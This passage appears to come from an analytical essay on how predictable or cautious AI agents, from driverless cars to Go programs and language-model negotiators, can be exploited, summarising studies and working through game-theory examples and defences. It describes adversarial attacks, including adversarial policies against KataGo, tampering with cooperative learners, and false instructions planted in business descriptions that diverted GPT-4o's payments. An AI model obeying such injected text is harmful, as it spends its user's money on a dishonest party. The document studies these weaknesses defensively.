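When partners might be using AI, average contributions fell from 9.53 to 7.39 tokens (22%), and average effort fell from 12.62 to 10.4 hours (18%). The paper reports these differences as 29% and 21% because it divides by the lower averages.

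The researchers had predicted the first result but expected effort to rise, because they thought AI advice would point everyone towards the best-paying outcome. Instead, people expected their partners to put in fewer hours (9.41 compared with 11.38). Exploitation can't explain lower effort, because nobody profits from holding back when the others work. Uncertainty is a better explanation, because someone who knows only that a partner may have consulted a chatbot can't tell what advice the partner received. When Atella-Suri and Kube asked two chatbots for advice on the second game 100 times each, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended no effort 81 times and Gemini 3 Fast recommended full effort 95 times.

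In the token game, people's expectations about what others would give hardly changed, but their estimate of what others would consider an appropriate contribution fell from 8.64 to 6.61 tokens. They also felt less close to partners who might be using AI. We can't tell from the experiment which of these changes lowered contributions. Everyone also played each game only once, so people had no chance to learn how their partners behaved.

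### Pedestrians and cars that always stop

Driverless cars are the clearest case of machines that people could exploit, because their designers have a strong reason to make them yield. The planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball modelled the meeting of a car and a pedestrian as a game of chicken in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018). His summary of the work, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), explains that pedestrians today usually wait even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose in a collision and the driver might be drunk or distracted.

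In the crossing game, this risk is the small probability *e* that the car keeps going. Nobody intends it as a deterrent, but when the penalty for a crash is 1,000 points, one driver in 500 failing to stop is enough to keep pedestrians on the kerb. If the car always stops, *e* is zero. Millard-Ball concludes that people could then cross whenever the car has room to brake, and cyclists could ride in the middle of the lane. Driverless cars would be slow in dense city centres, and some travellers would walk or cycle instead. He also expects driverless cars to cut in front of one another if they can count on each other to brake.

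The argument holds only if pedestrians know which cars are driverless. The Drive points out that while human drivers and computers share the streets, people may wait because they can't tell which is in control. The model also leaves out habit and fear, which can keep people from crossing even when they would be safe.

People seem more willing to say they would take advantage of a cautious driverless car than to do it. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises an Australian survey in which 493 people said they would be more willing to make a risky crossing in front of a driverless car than in front of a human driver. But in a French virtual-reality experiment with 60 people, participants started later and took longer to cross in front of driverless cars. They accepted shorter gaps in one situation, when a driverless car gave way in the near lane while an ordinary car approached in the far one.

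People may become bolder as they learn how a car drives. *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles* describes a virtual-reality study in which 30 people encountered cars that drove defensively, normally or aggressively. The driving style affected their trust in the cars, and trust was strongly correlated with the time they spent jaywalking. The study was small, and participants faced no risk of being injured by the virtual cars.

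### Waymo's more assertive driving

Waymo's self-driving cars used to have a reputation for extreme politeness in San Francisco. *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that the cars would wait if another car reached a stop sign at the same time, and would let in drivers trying to get round a turning vehicle. Chris Ludwick, a senior product director at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive", and that this was necessary for expanding in such a busy city.

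Ludwick's explanation was that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. For example, a car that never crosses a double yellow line gets stuck behind a stopped delivery truck that a human driver would go round, as Waymo's cars now do. One regular passenger remembered sitting for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. That delay came from the taxi's rigidity rather than from exploitation, because the people unloading gained nothing from its wait. Waymo's decision is therefore good evidence that constant caution caused problems, but weak evidence that other road users were taking advantage of it.

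Most of the evidence about how the cars behaved after the change is anecdotal. Bindley saw or heard of a Waymo that set off from a four-way stop alongside another car instead of waiting its turn, two that changed lanes together in a tunnel, and one that police stopped after an illegal U-turn. Residents also described cars rolling through stop signs, although Waymo says it designs them to stop completely. These anecdotes can't establish how common the behaviour is or whether the new programming caused it.

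Waymo's cars don't always yield to pedestrians either. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* reports that Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, recorded more than a dozen failing to stop for him at a marked crosswalk within a week. Waymo told him that its software tries to predict whether a person will cross. This is a small sample from one person at one crosswalk, but it shows that pedestrians can't safely rely on Waymo's cars to yield like the ones in Millard-Ball's model.

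Reports from 2026 describe more incidents but don't settle the cause. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists and disruption to emergency services. In November, *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, 2026) described a video of a Waymo trying to get round police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. That could be misplaced assertiveness, or the software may not have recognised what the police were doing.

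### The safety reason for yielding

The crash figures are much more reliable than the anecdotes about driving style. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, found that Waymo's driverless cars in four cities had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, per mile, than human drivers (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) puts the driverless distance at about 50 million miles. Waymo's own data, reported in eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*, show a 96% lower rate of injury crashes at intersections, where yielding matters most.

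These comparisons are with human drivers, who can be drunk, tired or distracted. They don't separate the benefit of yielding from the benefit of constant attention, and they can't show whether the assertive cars are less safe than the earlier, more cautious ones.

Still, the crossing game shows why a car should usually yield when it is unsure. Let *r* be the chance that a pedestrian steps out regardless, and again suppose the car loses 1,000 points in a crash. The car earns 3(1 − *r*) − 1,000*r* by going and *r* by yielding, so going is better only if *r* is below about 0.3%. Even if some pedestrians take advantage, the car loses far less by missing a turn than by crashing.

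A car can be somewhat assertive at far less risk if it starts moving while it can still brake. At a four-way stop, it can begin to move when its turn comes and stop again if another driver keeps coming. This lets it take turns it would otherwise lose to drivers who are hesitating or who expect it to wait. It doesn't work against someone who knows that the car will always brake, because for that person *e* is still zero.

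Something other than the threat of a crash has to deter people from taking advantage of cautious machines. In the crossing game, pushing ahead on the other side's turn gains 2 points, so a fine that takes away more than 2 points on average would remove the incentive. Millard-Ball mentions stricter enforcement against jaywalking, fences, and the removal of crosswalks. He also suggests the opposite approach, giving city streets over to pedestrians. If a city wants more people to walk, it benefits from driverless cars being easy to cross in front of, though the cars' passengers will have longer trips.

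Making cars yield less can also be dangerous, because people may keep relying on the old behaviour. *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* tested something similar in a simulator, where 53 people learned to rely on a display that signalled when a car was yielding. Waymo's cars have such a display on their roofs. The first time the signal was wrong, 36% of the participants were on the road as the car passed. The second time, five of the 25 people in one group were on the road, compared with none of the 28 in the other.

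## Artificial counterparties that exploit an agent's habits

A pedestrian learns how driverless cars behave from a few encounters on the street. A program can practise against a copy of an agent thousands of times and keep whatever earns it the most. The agent's exploitability is the most that such a partner can gain by playing a best response to the agent's fixed policy. Write π for the agent's policy, ρ for the partner's, U for the partner's average payoff and b for a benchmark payoff:

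exploitability of π = (the highest U(ρ, π) over all ρ) − b

In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the benchmark b is what the partner would earn if both sides played perfectly, and whatever the partner earns above b equals the agent's loss. Bargaining has no such natural benchmark, but an even split is a reasonable choice.

Suppose an agent is selling an item that costs it 40 to a buyer who values it at 100, and it accepts the first offer of 50 or more. A buyer who doesn't know this might offer 70, so that each side gains 30. A buyer who knows the threshold offers 50 and gains 50, leaving the agent with 10. The agent's exploitability is the buyer's extra gain, 50 − 30 = 20. A hostile buyer could make the agent lose all 30 by refusing to deal, but this is sabotage rather than exploitation, because the buyer would lose its own 30 too.

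Keeping the threshold secret gives little protection. If refusals carry no penalty, the buyer can offer 41, then 42, and so on, and the agent will accept the tenth offer. A buyer that meets many copies of the agent can find the threshold in six offers by halving the range of possible thresholds each time.

### One attacker among peaceful players

*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) showed how much a habit of trusting others could hurt players based on language models. It changed the rules of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers negotiate and fight over territory. Each year, a player earns a point for every supply centre it controls beyond its number of military units, so disarming raises a player's score as long as nobody attacks. Players based on GPT-4 mostly disarmed and did well together.

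The researchers then added an exploiter, which went through three stages:

1. It played like the others until they had ten or fewer units between them, or until three years had passed.
2. It switched to a program trained to conquer territory in the ordinary game.
3. Once it held more than ten centres, or with two years left, it disarmed and collected points.

Even a single exploiter profited at the other players' expense. It relied on them to disarm early and to keep trusting a neighbour that had begun to attack. Mukobi and colleagues describe these players as "extremely dovish and credulous". The estimates are rough because the researchers ran only one game with each set of exploiters, and a better exploiter might have gained more.

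The same study contains a remedy. The researchers proved that, on a simplified map with at least six players, everyone can safely disarm early if the other players respond to any attack by seizing the attacker's centres. The proof fails when players disarm two years before the final year, because the others may not have time to retaliate.

Conditional cooperation can make an agent less exploitable. Suppose two players play ten rounds of the earlier game, in which they share or fight over an item worth 2. If the agent always shares, a partner who always fights earns 20, which is 10 more than by always sharing. If the agent instead shares first and then copies the partner's previous move, a partner who always fights earns 2 in the first round and ½ in each of the other nine, when both fight, for a total of 6.5. The most a partner can earn against this agent is 11, for example by sharing nine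 times and fighting in the last round, so the agent's exploitability falls from 10 to 1.

An honest stranger who always shares still earns 10. But if the agent misreads one of the stranger's moves as an attack, it fights in the next round and the stranger loses a point. Conditional cooperation also gives no protection in a single meeting, or against a partner who can return under a new name.

### Tampering with cooperative learners

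Fujimoto and Pedersen (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks in Cooperative AI*, looked for weaknesses in three methods that help artificial agents learn to cooperate. Each method relies on a regularity that an attacker could use:

- With public beliefs, agents use a common formula to infer each other's hidden information from their actions. An attacker who distorts the results can mislead the whole group.
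- With mean-field methods, agents respond to the average of what a large group sees or does. Many changes that are too small to notice can add up to a shift in the average.
- In models of social dilemmas, a measure of behaviour determines whether a policy counts as cooperating or defecting. An attacker can push agents over the threshold into defecting.

The researchers tested only the attack on public beliefs. Two players each held one of 12 items and had to agree on a trade after sending one signal each. After 1,000 training episodes, nearly all the groups that were not attacked played almost perfectly, while groups with distorted beliefs reached that level much less often. This is better evidence of sabotage than of exploitation, because the attacker gained nothing from the agents' failure and could change numbers inside them during training, whereas an ordinary partner can only make moves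 in the game.

### Strong Go programs with a weak spot

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. The adversary planned ahead by using KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. Using only legal moves, it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, although it loses to human amateurs. It did this by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and leave it open to capture. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several Go programs.

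If both sides play each colour equally often, two perfect players will each win half their games on average. KataGo's opponent won 97% of games, so KataGo's exploitability was at least 0.47 out of a maximum of 0.5. KataGo had become superhuman by playing against itself, and a copy with the same blind spot had little chance of revealing it.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developers had added positions from the attack to its training, and the original adversary no longer won any games. But after further training that took 8% as much computation as the defence, the adversary won 92%. The researchers also trained KataGo over nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns improving. A new adversary still won 81% of games, using less than 5% as much computation as the defender, though it did worse when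 KataGo searched further ahead. Finally, they built a Go program on a different type of network, and it lost to the same kind of attack.

Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring, which people can easily teach a novice to avoid. KataGo had learned to stop particular variations but not the ring in general. *Beyond the Board* (2024) reports that finding new attacks did take more computation with the defences than without them. These attackers all needed a copy of the program to practise on, and an agent built on a publicly available model gives every partner that opportunity.

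Making KataGo's moves more random would probably not help much, because it misjudges the ring itself. Randomising helps when a partner could exploit knowing which of several acceptable actions an agent will take next. Suppose a buyer's agent inspects every fourth delivery from a supplier. The supplier gains 2 from an undetected short delivery and loses 10 if the agent catches it. If the supplier knows the pattern, it can cheat safely three times out of four. If the agent instead inspects each delivery with a probability of one quarter, cheating earns ¾ × 2 − ¼ × 10 = −1 on average.

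The agent can publish the inspection rate as long as it keeps each draw secret. An honest supplier faces as many inspections as before on average, but can't predict them, so it has to allow for a delay with every delivery.

### Markets that reward the first offer

Agents that buy and sell for people may have habits that are much easier to find than KataGo's. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft built a simulated market in which language models represented both customers and businesses. The smaller version had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with them, received proposals and paid. A purchase had value only if it included everything the customer had asked for.

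Every model favoured the first proposal it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding first, although the smallest gap they report is below that range. GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor to make a proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%. A business's place in the search results affected the leading models' choices much less.

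Longer lists of search results also made customers worse off. Increasing the number of results from 3 to 100 reduced their total gains by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that agents with more options contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted an early proposal from one of them.

Some agents were also open to cruder manipulation. Businesses could write descriptions containing fake awards, invented reviews or false instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but false instructions often diverted all of GPT-4o's payments to the dishonest business.

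No business in this market learned from its earlier sales, so the experiment revealed an exploitable habit but no business exploiting it. A business could easily discover the habit by varying its response time and watching its sales. The reported results also don't show how much worse a first proposal could be before an agent would wait for another, which determines the customer's loss.

A buyer's agent can avoid rewarding speed by collecting offers until an announced deadline. It can also choose a pricing rule that a single seller can't exploit even if it knows the rule. Suppose the agent promises to buy from the seller with the lowest offer but pay the amount of the second-lowest offer, and three sellers have costs of 40, 50 and 60. If they all ask for their costs, the lowest-cost seller wins and receives 50. It would still receive 50 if it asked for 45, and it would lose the sale if it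 asked for 55. No seller can gain by asking for less than its cost.

An honest seller who is slow to reply now has the same chance as the others and doesn't have to guess what the agent will accept. The drawbacks are that everyone has to wait for the deadline and the buyer pays 10 more than the winner's cost. Sellers can still defeat the rule by agreeing to ask for high prices.

### Bargaining for people who don't notice

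Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents by having them trade real belongings. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then negotiated for them without further input. The employees carried out the trades from one run, in which agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The company also ran three parallel versions. Two of the four runs used only Claude Opus 4.5, and in the other two each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

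For the same item, an Opus seller earned $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large given the median price of $12. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Yet people rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, and of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in another, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices.

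*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) likewise found that more capable models captured more of the possible gains and more reliably avoided contracts that left them worse off than no deal. Neither result shows that stronger models won by anticipating the habits of weaker ones. Anthropic also did not make its market especially competitive. But the survey suggests that people may not complain when a partner exploits their agent, so designers can't rely on complaints to detect exploitation.

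An agent can know what its partner wants and still fail to exploit that partner. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate car sales with ten terms, such as price, colour and warranty. When only the sellers received a ranked list of what the buyers cared about, the sellers' average score fell from 0.45 to 0.40 and the buyers' rose from 0.65 to 0.72, on a scale where 0 is the walk-away point and 1 is ideal. The sellers correctly identified the buyers' wishes in their reasoning, but mostly used this knowledge to accommodate the buyers.

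Final prices followed the first price proposed and had little to do with how much either side cared about price. A partner that knew this could open with an extreme offer.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer that learned to do so. It practised on 802 products against a seller that never changed its policy. The reward was the share of the bargaining range that the buyer captured:

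(budget − price) / (budget − seller's cost)

The buyer earned nothing from a failed negotiation. Before training, it tended to open close to its budget. Given a budget of $56 for a $70 item, it offered $50, the seller asked for $60, and the buyer went straight to $56. In training, it first learned to open very low, then went through a period when sellers kept walking away, and finally learned to open low and make gradual concessions. After training, it opened at $10 for the same item and paid $30.

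| Buyer | Reward with the seller used in training | Reward with GPT-5.4 as seller |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.01 | −0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| After training | 0.77 | 0.41 |

The trained buyer's reward fell by almost half when it faced an unfamiliar seller, GPT-5.4. But when GPT-5.4 was the buyer, its reward fell by more than half between the same two sellers, though it had not practised against either. GPT-5.4 therefore seems to have been a tougher seller in general. The trained buyer had probably learned general bargaining skill and tactics that work on many language models, not just the quirks of one seller. GPT-5.4 is no longer OpenAI's latest model, so these figures are weak evidence of how current models would do.

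Ordinary programs can also out-bargain language models. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra et al., 2026) compared nine language models with purpose-built negotiating programs in a simulated freight market. The models did significantly worse than the two strongest programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and never did significantly better. The study compared earnings in the same role, and none of the programs learned during the tournament, so the results reflect bargaining strength more than exploitation. One program that had trained only in isolated negotiations found a match 62% of the time in a balanced market, but only 16% of the time when customers were scarce and rivals competed for them.

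### What limits on concessions cost

In their experiments, Liu and colleagues protected the seller by telling it to refuse nearly all offers. The trained buyer's reward then fell to 0.12, while GPT-5.4, which had no special training in exploiting sellers, earned about nothing.

The opening example shows the same trade-off. Suppose the item still costs the agent 40, buyers' values are spread evenly between 40 and 100, and every buyer knows the lowest price the agent will accept:

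| Lowest price accepted | Buyers who can make a deal | Agent's average gain per buyer | Buyers' average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 83% | 8.3 | 20.8 |
| 60 | 67% | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| 70 | 50% | 15.0 | 7.5 |
| 80 | 33% | 13.3 | 3.3 |

The agent earns most with a limit of 70. A buyer who values the item at 100 can then get no more than an even split, so the agent's exploitability with that buyer is zero. But half of all buyers can no longer make a deal, even though each would have paid more than the item cost.

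Randomising the limit is a worse solution here. Suppose the agent draws it evenly between 50 and 90 and allows only one offer. A buyer who values the item at 100 does best by offering 75, and the sale fails 37.5% of the time even though both sides would have gained. The agent earns about 22 on average from this buyer, more than the 10 it would earn with a known limit of 50 but less than the 30 with a known limit of 70.

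Asking agents to demand something in return for every concession may also cause more negotiations to fail. Cosentino and colleagues required both sides to state, before each offer, what they would give up and what they wanted in return. Among agents that knew each other's preferences, failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals they made were no more efficient. With 100 negotiations per condition, the increase could be due to chance.

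A limit works only if a partner can't talk the agent out of it. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) therefore describes a freight system in which a fixed program calculates every price and the language model only writes messages. A partner could still learn the program's schedule. If an agent selling an item starts at 90 and comes down by 5 each round to a floor of 70, a buyer who knows this waits four rounds and pays 70, while an honest stranger in a hurry may pay 90. If the agent posted a fixed price of 70 instead, both buyers would pay the same and neither would have to negotiate. A stranger who could pay only 60 would still leave without the item, and the agent would lose the 20 it could have earned from that sale.
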